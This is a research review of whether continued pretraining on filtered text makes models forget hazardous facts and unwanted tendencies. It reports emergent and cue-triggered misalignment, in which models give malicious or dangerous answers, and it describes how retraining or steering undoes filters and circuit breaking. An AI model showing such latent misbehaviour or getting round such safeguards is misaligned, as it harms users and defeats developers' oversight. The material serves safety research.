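The first row is the closest to training on filtered text. It covers Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which are general models trained further on very large collections of code or mathematics. The mathematics models forgot more than the coding models, and larger models forgot less than smaller ones. A filter that removes a few percent of ordinary text changes the subject matter far less, so a model should lose fewer general facts. It could still lose more of the facts the filter targets, which these benchmarks don't measure separately.

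Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured how much models forget of material that further training leaves out completely. Their models predict missing parts of protein sequences, much as a language model predicts words. The researchers took 650-million-parameter models that had trained without viral proteins and trained them further on viral proteins alone, for at most 1.3 billion tokens. By the time the loss on viral proteins had fallen by 0.36 to 0.44 nats, the loss on all other proteins had risen by only 0.011 to 0.026 nats. The models forgot very little of what the new data omitted, although an average loss can hide that particular facts were forgotten.

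### What makes a fact last

A fact starts to fade as soon as a model stops reading about it. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, showed this by inventing passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters, slipped the passages in among the ordinary text, and checked at every step how probable the model found the key phrase. Its log-probability, ℓ, jumped after each exposure and then sank again, quickly at first and more slowly later. They measure how much of the gain is left after t steps as

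R(t) = (ℓ after t steps − ℓ before the first exposure) / (ℓ at its peak − ℓ before the first exposure)

R is the fraction of the peak benefit that remains, falling from 1 at the peak to 0 when none is left. A model accumulates knowledge of a fact only if the fact appears again in training before R reaches 0. The team suggests this is why language models store so little knowledge of rarely mentioned subjects.

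Training on the identical passage ten times raised the log-probability more than training on ten paraphrases, but the gain also faded faster, and the two were about equal after 2,000 steps. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) had already found that vision and speech models similarly forgot examples that appeared only early in training.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a larger scale. They inserted book passages, biographies and exam questions into pretraining data, some once and others up to 256 times. In one set of runs, they trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and confined the insertions to one part of the run. The finished model had not memorized text inserted only in the first quarter. Inserting the text only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading it over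 the whole run.

The same number of repetitions also left a weaker memory in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion. Larger models needed fewer repetitions to memorize something. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on many differently worded versions of a biography was better at supplying details from the person's name alone than a model trained on exact copies.

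A model's memory of a text's wording is therefore partly separate from its memory of the facts. Unlearning methods show the same split. The benchmark *DUSK* (2025) applied several of them to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and reports that most stopped it from reproducing the text, but that it still answered questions about the content correctly.

These results don't show that a short continuation will erase rare facts. Wei and colleagues' early insertions had 75 billion tokens in which to fade, while the continuations described earlier last about one billion. The facts that a released model retains have also survived all the training that followed them, so as a group they are more durable than facts in general. Facts that appeared mainly near the end of training are an exception, because little training followed them.

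Still, a capability filter targets specialist facts that appear in few documents, and a model should forget those before the facts that MMLU tests. A steady MMLU score after training on filtered text is therefore weak evidence that the model still knows the specialist facts.

A model can also retain information that it no longer outputs. Wei and colleagues say their tests give only a lower bound on what a model has memorized. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that email addresses a model had stopped reproducing sometimes became extractable again after it trained on text that shared word sequences with them. The new text supplied part of the addresses, but the model seems to have retained some trace of the rest.

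### When a lost answer is not a lost fact

Some of the forgetting that researchers measure is a change in how the model answers. Harmon and colleagues noticed that a coding model, when asked who was the president of the United States, might give a reply followed by program code, with the answer buried inside. Giving the model a few sample questions first reduced the problem. When the options in a multiple-choice question were numbers, other models trained on code answered with the number instead of the option's letter. An automatic grader can mark these answers wrong even though the model has retained the knowledge.

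Zheng and colleagues named this "spurious forgetting" in 2025. It can be recognized when slight retraining restores a lost score. Harmon and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Kotha and colleagues, which concluded that fine-tuning had skewed how the model inferred the task from a prompt, rather than erasing its abilities.

Retraining can test whether a model still has certain facts only if the retraining data leaves those facts out, as in Deeb and Roger's experiment. Suppose a model's score on an exam falls from 60% to 45% after continued pretraining. If brief retraining on half the questions brings the score on the other half back to 60%, the model had kept those facts and had only stopped giving them in the expected form.

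The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model remembers something it never read. TOFU, a common unlearning benchmark, consists of questions about invented authors. According to *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), a model trained only on the benchmark's retained questions still answered a considerable share of the withheld ones, probably because the two sets are similar. If a model scores 30% on the withheld questions after continued training, that score means little without a comparison score from a model that never saw them.

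A model can fail a test on facts it still stores, which is called spurious forgetting and leads to overestimates of how much knowledge was lost. It can also lose a fact and still infer the right answer by luck, which hides the loss. Both errors are likely to be worse in a small study that uses one test format and has no comparison model trained without the facts.

### Is a procedure harder to lose than a fact?

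A model can learn part of a procedure from documents about other things. In 2024, Ruis and colleagues estimated which pretraining documents had most influenced a model's answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer and differed from one question to the next. For mathematical problems of the same type, the same documents recurred, and many of them showed how to reach a solution with a formula or code. If that holds for other skills, a filter that removes the documents about one task leaves much of the relevant training data in place.

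Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested this by withholding one skill at a time. In their clearest case, they trained a model on records of chess games but never trained it to predict the moves players make when their king is in check (under attack). The rules require a player in check to deal with the attack at once. The model gave 48% of its probability to moves that were illegal only because of the check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model.

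Yet the model was good at choosing among the legal replies. In positions with at least two legal replies, the one it ranked highest matched the player's actual move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the normal model and 30% for guessing. It had learned from other positions what makes a good move, and mostly lacked the rule that a player must respond to a check. Models trained only on games without checks did about as well.

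When Marosi and Antal restored the missing moves to the training data, the models learned the skill from less than 1% of the data a new model needed, or 3% to 7.5% including a short warm-up. An arbitrary rule of the same difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data, so the advantage came from something the models had already learned about chess. Marosi and Antal found a similar pattern when they cut the Rust code in a 7-billion-parameter model's training data to 3% of the usual amount.

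Not every part of a skill carried over. A chess player can't block a check by a knight. Training a chess model on replies to knight checks raised its probability of replying legally to them from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, its probability of replying legally fell slightly, from 39% to 35%.

The difference between procedures and facts is also one of degree. Marosi and Antal ran the same kind of experiment on countries' capitals and found that the rest of the text helped the model somewhat there too.

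All of these models were trained from scratch, but the results suggest what continued pretraining on filtered text would do. If the filter removes papers on dangerous viruses, the model still trains on text about laboratory technique, statistics and how to write instructions, so it keeps using the general skills that a hazardous procedure shares with harmless ones. Details that appeared only in the removed papers, such as a particular quantity, should fade as quickly as other rare facts. The model might then retain the outline of a procedure but lose an essential step. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction.

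### What the standard hazard test measures

Most studies of hazardous knowledge use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Its biology section, WMDP-Bio, has four-option questions on subjects such as virology and the history of biological weapons. Experts wrote the questions to be harmless but related to dangerous knowledge, so a model that can't answer them probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too.

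In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they made two stricter versions. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second is a cloze test of 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options together. They measure the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own, adjust for length, and take the most probable as its choice.

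The cloze version is the better test of stored facts because the model can't compare the options and eliminate the implausible ones. But neither version requires the model to write an answer. To guide someone through a procedure, a model has to include every important step, put the steps in a workable order, and help when something goes wrong. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP-Bio doesn't measure biological risk directly.

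Scores on isolated facts are also a poor predictor of success at a whole task. If a procedure has 20 essential steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the entire procedure right 12% of the time. At 80% accuracy per step, that falls to about 1%. A ten-point drop on a test of facts could therefore mean a roughly tenfold drop in how often the model gets the whole procedure right. But the effect could also be negligible if the model can work out the missing step or the user can look it up.

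Two studies come closer to testing what a model can do. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and had their models write free-form answers to consumer health questions. Marosi and Antal had theirs complete 212 programming tasks in Rust and checked whether the code compiled. Neither subject is hazardous, and neither study continued training an ordinary model on filtered text. The published evidence leaves open whether such training does anything to reduce a model's ability to guide a person through a hazardous procedure.

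### Models that never read the documents

Filtering the data from the start of training shows how much a model's knowledge depends on the removed documents, which sets an upper limit on what leaving them out only later could plausibly achieve. In the largest open experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens in a midtraining stage they call "annealing", which included many scientific papers.

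Their strong filter removed every document with two or more terms from a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 papers related to biological threats. This took out 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those for annealing. Their weak filter sent the flagged documents to a second classifier and removed only those that it also judged hazardous. EleutherAI published the scores for different combinations, before and after annealing:

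| Pretraining text | Annealing text | Multiple choice, before → after annealing | Cloze, before → after annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | 38.3% → 43.0% | 36.1% → 36.3% |
| Strong filter | Strong filter | 33.3% → 35.4% | 25.7% → 24.4% |
| Strong filter | Weak filter | 33.3% → 34.0% | 25.7% → 26.8% |
| Weak filter | Strong filter | 33.5% → 36.8% | 24.7% → 25.2% |
| Weak filter | Weak filter | 33.5% → 35.3% | 24.7% → 25.7% |

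The model trained with the strong filter throughout had a cloze score at chance, and its multiple-choice score was 42% closer to chance than the unfiltered model's. Its MMLU score was 43.2%, only 1.7 points below the unfiltered model's.

Annealing raised the multiple-choice score in every row, even where the filters had removed the hazardous papers. So some of the unfiltered model's gain must come from something other than new hazardous facts, probably practice with the question-and-answer text in the annealing data. The cloze scores hardly changed. With about 1,000 questions, differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

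The table lacks the most useful combination for continued pretraining, which is unfiltered pretraining followed by filtered annealing. That run would be a filter-only continuation of 50 billion tokens, with the first row as its control. It would take about 1,800 H100 hours, at 36 per billion tokens, and cost roughly $3,600. EleutherAI has released the starting checkpoint, and O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtering code.

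In the first row, another 50 billion tokens of training, with the hazardous papers included, left the unfiltered model's cloze score almost unchanged. If including those papers late in training adds so little, omitting them might also have little effect. But the papers may have kept the score from falling, as repeated exposures kept a model from forgetting a fact in Chang and colleagues' work.

#### Training on unrelated text

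O'Brien and colleagues also trained several finished models on Wikipedia articles to see whether ordinary further training would undo their safeguards. Some of these models had been pretrained on unfiltered data and then put through circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Before the Wikipedia training, the strongest version of circuit breaking had lowered the unfiltered model's score to 27.4% on the multiple-choice test, well below any of the filtered models, and to 24.4% on the cloze test, about as low as filtering did. Training on Wikipedia quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but didn't change the filtered models' scores.

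It is very unlikely that only one group of models learned the hazardous facts from the Wikipedia articles, so the circuit-broken models must have retained them. For a model with safeguards of this kind, continued training on filtered text alone could even raise the score on hazardous knowledge. The team gave the unfiltered model the same training, which comes close to the missing test, but drew no conclusions about that model.

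Other unlearning methods may have longer-lasting effects. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tested unlearning four topics one after another in three models, and reports that knowledge unlearned with the JensUn++ method did not resurface.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use hazardous information when the prompt supplied it, a limit of filtering that closed-book tests don't measure. The team also had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false information and mixed the results into the annealing data. This brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the test scores. The team suspects that the papers made the model more familiar with biology generally, which helped it guess. Tice and colleagues had much more success adding documents to change a tendency, perhaps because a document about a well-behaved AI shows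 the model what to do, whereas a false paper only competes with the true ones.

#### How much a filter lets through

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect. The researchers used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of a third of the margin above chance, with no significant drop in other abilities. Even the unfiltered model scored only slightly above chance, and the researchers left retraining to future work.

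Rathi and Radford got a much larger effect by filtering individual tokens, so that a mostly harmless document could stay in the data without its medical passages. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the model still matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. After token filtering, the model scored near chance on two medical exams, and its written answers to health questions were about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's.

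One likely reason for the gap is that document filters miss scraps of information in text about other subjects. GPT-2 picked up some French this way, from short quotations in English documents. Marosi and Antal's results show why scraps matter. If a model trains on a fraction f of the material for a skill, they find that its odds of success are roughly those of a fully trained model multiplied by

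(f + τ)/(1 + τ)

Here τ is the help the model gets from the rest of its text. In their chess models, τ fell from about 0.15 early in training to 0.015 later. A perfect filter (f = 0) would then leave the model with 13% of the full odds early and 1.5% later. A filter that misses a tenth of the material would leave it with 22% early and 11% later. So as the model improves, a perfect filter cuts its odds by a larger share, and a leak raises the remaining odds by a larger factor.

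Leaks of this size are realistic. *DETER* (2026) reports that a medical filter tuned in the usual way to best balance misses against false alarms would have left 15% of the medical documents in the data. If continued training relied on filtering alone, the leaked documents would keep reinforcing facts the model already knows, which is another reason to expect those facts to last.

#### Retraining a filtered model

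Further training can undo even complete filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on papers about biological threats, the models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards. That is still a small amount of training, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the data would be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

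The time a model takes to relearn information is also an imperfect measure of what it lacks. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that relearning speed depends partly on how a network's weights are arranged, not only on the information in them.

The protein study removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtering harmed larger models more. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations, scaling up the filtered models improved performance on viral proteins only 36% as much as scaling up the unfiltered ones did. On other proteins, the improvement was 99% as large. Retraining then restored the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model.

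Larger protein models also needed a larger share of their original training data to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford's larger language models needed a smaller share, so it is unclear whether filtering becomes easier or harder to undo as models grow. Some filtered models may have less to relearn than their developers intended. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found information related to virulence in the internal states of a biological model trained on filtered data.

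A model that only continues its training on filtered text has an advantage over all of these, because it was originally trained on the removed documents. It should need no more retraining than a model that was never trained on them, unless the continued training has made the network worse at learning.

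## Are the old tendencies erased, or only made less likely?

In nearly every case that researchers have tested, a short round of later training made an unwanted tendency rare without erasing it. The tendency returned when a prompt resembled the text that had produced it, when researchers trained the model on bad examples again, or when they changed a few values inside the network. In relearning tests, facts that seemed to have been removed return in much the same way.

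Nearly all of this evidence comes from fine-tuning on conversations or from preference training. These methods train a model directly on the behavior the developer wants, so a tendency that survives them will probably also survive continued pretraining on filtered text alone.

### How quickly clean data reverses a bad disposition

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice when asked about unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. It is a convenient test case because researchers know when the model acquired the bad disposition and how it behaved before.

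Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice on eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. They then tried to reverse it in a GPT-4o model misaligned by training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 steps of fine-tuning on secure code, or about 120 examples, only 0.1% of the model's answers to 44 questions were malicious or promoted something illegal or unethical. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

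This can be read as a relearning test of the *good* disposition. It returned after about a fiftieth as many examples as the team had used to suppress it, and health advice alone could hardly have taught the model how to answer questions about ruling the world. Training on insecure code had therefore left most of the good disposition in place.

To find out what happened to the bad disposition, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Theirs had about 2.1 million features, including the "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially raising this feature's activation made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and lowering it made misaligned models behave better.

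Training on health advice reduced the feature's activity but did not return it to its original level. Some unwanted behaviors had also not fully returned to normal after 180 steps, and the model realigned on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one realigned on secure code. The health advice mainly stopped the bad behavior from spreading to other subjects and did less to reduce the insecure coding that had started it.

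In another of the team's experiments, the toxic feature rose noticeably when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, but the model still gave no misaligned answers, so a test of outputs alone would have missed the change. Even if the feature had returned exactly to its original level, it wouldn't have been erased, because the original GPT-4o has it too.

### Can a corrected model go bad again?

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on sound advice about the same questions, then on the risky advice again. About 40 examples of sound advice sharply reduced misaligned answers, and the model stayed well behaved even when training on the risky advice resumed.

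The team then noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the apparently rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign a realigned model again. Some of the original effect had come from this difference in format rather than from values. The result shows that a count such as "120 examples" can depend heavily on which examples are used. But the team used only one model and trained small adapters rather than all its weights, so the result doesn't show that the speed of OpenAI's reversal was also an artifact.

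Becoming misaligned a second time also doesn't prove that a trace of the first misalignment survived. The risky advice had misaligned the original model, so it could have done the same to a model with no trace left. A proper relearning test would compare how many examples it took to misalign the model each time. Even that comparison would not be conclusive, because the arrangement of the weights can also affect how fast a model relearns. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* rescaled some of an unfiltered model's attention weights without changing its outputs, which increased the typical number of updates the model needed to reach 60% accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 125 to 225.

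Repeatedly misaligning and realigning a model seems to keep it from fully returning to either earlier state. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of misalignment and realignment. In one version, both directions used the same pairs of answers, and only the label saying which answer was better changed. Each round of misalignment left the model less unsafe than the previous one had, while each round of realignment left it more unsafe, and the scores settled between the original extremes.

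### Bad behavior that waits for a cue

A model that passes an ordinary test may still misbehave when something in the prompt resembles its old training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this by asking each question in its usual form and again with a cue. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text. For models trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, it was a mention of fishing or the sea. These are the results for GPT-4o:

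| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| Good conversations mixed with 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Good conversations mixed with 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Near 0% | 0.41% |

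The second and third rows show that making good conversations a tenth of the data was enough to keep the problem from appearing in the ordinary test. With the cue, the misaligned share was almost as high at 20% insecure code as at 90%.

The last row is closest to continued pretraining on filtered text, since the clean data came after the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues stress that misalignment was ten times as common with the cue as without it, but 0.41% is only about ten of 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions from three models), and two of the questions produced most of the effect. The clean conversations didn't include the Python template used as the cue, yet they removed nearly all of the misbehavior that appeared with it. The original GPT-4o had none of the misbehavior that remained. The team found similar results with another set of clean data and with DeepSeek-V3.1.

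As with toxicity after toxic prompts, the improvement spread into contexts that the clean data lacked, without reaching them completely.

#### When clean data strengthens the cue

Clean data can also teach a model *when* to misbehave. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) with a variant of the experiment on archaic bird names. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 600 requests from a user named Michael, each answered with an outdated bird name. When Michael asked about other things, the model adopted a 19th-century persona in only 8% of its answers. When the team added 20,000 bird requests from other users, answered with current names, the persona appeared in 72% of answers to Michael and stayed rare for everyone else.

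They explain this with a simple regression model. In the original data, questions about birds and the name Michael always appear together, so either could predict the old-fashioned answers. Training ties the style mostly to the kind of question, which is the larger and more easily learned signal, so the style doesn't carry over to ordinary conversation. The added examples contain the same kind of question without the old-fashioned answers, so only the name still predicts the style. General instruction data had no such effect in this experiment because it didn't provide this contrast.

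The same thing happened with examples of cheating on tasks, which came with an instruction that explicitly encouraged cheating. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time under that instruction. Adding honest answers to similar tasks, given under an ordinary instruction, raised the rate to about 16% under the cheating instruction but not under the ordinary one.

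A leaky filter could create similar conditions. If it removed abuse from most web pages but missed it on one forum with a distinctive layout, the clean pages would help the model associate abuse with that layout. An evaluation with ordinary prompts would not detect this association. This is only a possibility, because Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small language models on purpose-built data and did not test pretraining. In their experiments, the clean examples also had to closely resemble the bad ones to have their full effect.

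### What stays in the weights

Experiments on outputs can show that a tendency returns, but not where it was in the meantime. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for it in a 24-layer version of GPT-2. Each layer of a transformer includes a block of neurons that adds something to the model's internal state, x:

MLP(x) = Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each neuron i has a key, kᵢ, and a value, vᵢ. The key determines which internal states switch the neuron on. When it is on, the neuron adds its value, which makes some words more likely and others less likely. The function σ keeps this contribution close to zero unless x points in roughly the same direction as the key.

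The team first found the direction in the model's internal state that best separates toxic from harmless comments. They then found several neurons whose values point in that direction and that promote insults or obscenities. They trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better of two continuations relative to the worse one. Each pair consisted of a harmless and a toxic continuation of the same Wikipedia sentence.

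On about 1,200 very provocative prompts, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet the toxic neurons' keys and values had barely changed. Small adjustments spread over earlier layers had shifted the internal state away from the toxic keys, so those neurons activated less. To check this, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten, which makes the neurons easier to activate. Toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and perplexity hardly changed.

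*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found that this account was incomplete. Lowering the activity of the toxic neurons in several original models to the level seen after DPO, without changing anything else, reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model. Most of the drop must therefore involve other neurons. This changes the explanation of how toxicity fell, but doesn't suggest that the toxic neurons were gone. It also means that multiplying the seven keys by ten shows what the trained model could still do, but is weaker evidence of what had made the original model toxic.

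DPO may change the weights unusually little. It penalizes departures from the original model, and Lee and colleagues suspect that this is why the changes were so small and widely spread. Ordinary next-token training has no such penalty, so continued pretraining could alter the toxic neurons more. But it doesn't need to alter them more to lower toxicity, as the earlier experiment with small adapters and frozen weights showed.

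#### Persona directions from the start of pretraining

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, asked how early such internal structure forms and how long it lasts. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal state that corresponds to a trait. To find one for evil, they had a model continue stories about an evil character and about a harmless one, averaged its internal state over each set, and subtracted:

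v = h̄(evil) − h̄(harmless)

Steering means adding a multiple of v to the model's internal state while it writes. If v is the right direction, the text becomes more evil.

Researchers extracted steering vectors for the traits evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous at 17 points in the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens, although humor developed much later than evil. Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant, after trillions more tokens and three stages of post-training. Their directions shifted during training, however, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means identical and unrelated directions would score near zero.

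Post-training made the traits harder to bring out, though not all at the same stage. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of steering towards impoliteness. The effects of steering towards evil and sycophancy fell during preference training, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining establishes a persona and post-training adjusts how strongly it shows. They found the same general pattern in Apertus, another open model.

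As a test of what a model retains, steering has a similar weakness to asking the model to play a bully, because the researcher supplies the trait. Success shows that the model can still express the trait in response to the old direction, not that it would do so unprompted. Olmo's pretraining data also kept including unpleasant characters after the early checkpoints, so the experiment shows that these directions survive post-training, but not that they would survive a long period without any such text.

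In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features like GPT-4o's in four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. Amplifying a single feature made 62% of answers from the largest model, Gemma 3, misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Steering the other way reduced misalignment, to about 1% of answers in some misaligned models.

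The team then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most strongly, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. A value filter would presumably target these documents. If fine-tuning on them barely changes an assistant, leaving them out of a short run of continued pretraining will probably change it even less.

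### Do models spring back to their pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general theory of why later training is so easy to undo. It starts from the fact that prediction and compression are equivalent: a token to which a model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode. A model with limited capacity that has trained on several datasets saves the most bits by fitting the largest one best. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that when a little new data disturbs such a model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. The product

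|Dᵢ| · ΔD_KL(model, Dᵢ)

is then about the same for every dataset i, where |Dᵢ| is the dataset's size and ΔD_KL measures how much further the model's predictions have moved from it.

The team compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring further than the stiff one. Alignment is the weak spring because it uses far less data than pretraining, so further training undoes it first. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance, where a model is hard to move away from its pretraining, and rebound, where it quickly returns to it.

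If a model were trained on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text and then a billion tokens of filtered text, the theory predicts that it would lose its fit to the filtered text 550 times as fast as its fit to the ordinary text. But the proof assumes that the datasets have separate, independent distributions, and filtered text is mostly the same kind of text as the ordinary text. The ratio could therefore apply at most to whatever makes the filtered text different.

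To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved models at three points during fine-tuning and trained each on answers written by another. Training a later model on an earlier one's answers always gave a lower loss than the reverse, which they take to mean that going back is easier than going forward. The gap was sometimes large (0.16 compared with 0.20) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 compared with 0.1721).

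In the rebound experiments, models were trained first on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on a larger number of positive reviews turned negative faster and ended up more negative. The same pattern appeared with safe and unsafe conversations. It was stronger in larger models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

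#### How well elasticity fits the other evidence

The theory fits the persona vectors and the toxic neurons well, since both came from pretraining and persisted through all later training. It also fits the finding that the same training on clean text reduced toxicity less in larger models. It can account for GPT-4o's quick recovery from training on insecure code, but only if applied more loosely. The model returned to being a polite assistant, which is the result of post-training, so the theory would have to attribute the resistance to all the training before the 6,000 bad examples, not just pretraining.

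Part of the rebound has a simpler explanation. The more positive a model has become, the lower the probability it gives to a negative review, and the larger the gradient when it trains on one. The first drop should therefore be steep whether or not anything is pulling the model back. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the theory, likewise links the loss of alignment to examples with large gradients. This doesn't explain why the most positive models ended up the most negative. In the earlier one-logit example, a model that starts further away can catch up with the others but never overtake them.

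The harder problem for elasticity is that the film-review experiment trained models on negative reviews, which would make any model more negative. An elastic model should also move back toward its earlier behavior when trained on neutral data. Tice and colleagues' models showed no such movement when trained on unrelated tasks. Minder and colleagues' models did lose some good behavior after chemistry training, but that training also disrupted them in other ways. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* found scores that settled between two states and showed no sign of returning to one of them.

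There is good evidence that suppressed tendencies are easy to bring back, but the evidence that they return spontaneously is mixed. After continued pretraining on filtered text alone, a tendency might stay suppressed through a good deal of neutral training and still return quickly when a user's prompt elicits it or a developer fine-tunes on data that encourages it. Ji and colleagues mention cleaning the original pretraining data as one remedy, because it changes the large dataset rather than adding a small one afterward, but they don't consider it cost-effective.

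## Does the contrast hold when both are measured on the same scale?

Much of the contrast between tendencies and facts comes from how researchers set up the comparison. They usually compare one broad tendency with thousands of separate facts, score the two differently, and train on text that is relevant to the tendency but not to the facts. When the new text contradicts a fact, continued pretraining can change the model's answer quickly, while unrelated tendencies mostly stay the same. No published study appears to have matched a tendency with a fact on all these points, so the two might still differ in kind.

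### Why a tone is easier to teach than the news

Developers see a similar contrast when they add something to a model, because fine-tuning teaches a style easily and new facts badly. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) tested both in *From Style to Facts*. To test style, they rewrote 1,500 short chatbot conversations in ten tones, such as sarcastic, melancholic and sycophantic, and fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro separately on 500 to 700 conversations in each tone. Another model then read one reply from each version and matched the replies to the tones. It got 96.3% right, compared with about 10% for guessing.

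For the fact experiment, they fine-tuned the same model on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sports events from 2024, after its original training data ended. The model then answered only 11% of questions about those events correctly.

Zhao and colleagues doubted that dispositions and factual knowledge differ in kind. A model can learn to write in British English, then to write as if it were British, then to act as an athlete competing for England at the World Cup, then to act as if England had won. The last step is the same as learning a fact, and no obvious point in the sequence separates style from knowledge.

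The two experiments also differed in how much the models had to learn. The team estimates that a tone carries about five bits of information, whereas the articles contained hundreds of facts, many of them numbers. The tone models also took a test that looked just like their training, while the fact models trained on articles and were tested with exam questions.

To separate these differences, the team fine-tuned nearly 700 Gemini models on made-up datasets and gave each model six kinds of test, which makes about 4,000 experiments. All of the differences turned out to matter:

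- Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of training text grew in proportion.
- Models learned numbers less well than other facts, such as which fossils turn up together. Their wrong numbers were nearly always of the right order of magnitude.
- Models learned less from encyclopedia-style articles than from questions and answers, even when the test was to fill a gap in such an article.
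- Models usually did best when the test resembled the training. Practice with direct questions did little to help them use a fact in a longer chain of reasoning.

A model learned facts about a persona it was supposed to play, such as a park ranger, about as well as it learned facts about other people, real or invented. This is direct evidence against a boundary between values and facts, but the test was limited. The team taught personas only through role-play conversations, and some of the persona facts were details, such as how many miles of trail the ranger knew, rather than values.

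Zhao and colleagues also tested only adding information, with datasets of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, so their results don't show that a model loses a tone sooner than a fact. They excluded continued pretraining, where they expect different trends.

But the same mismatches occur in research on filtered text. Researchers who continue a model's training on clean web pages often test its toxicity by having it continue sentences from the web, the same task it was just trained on. They test its knowledge with exam questions, which weren't part of that training.

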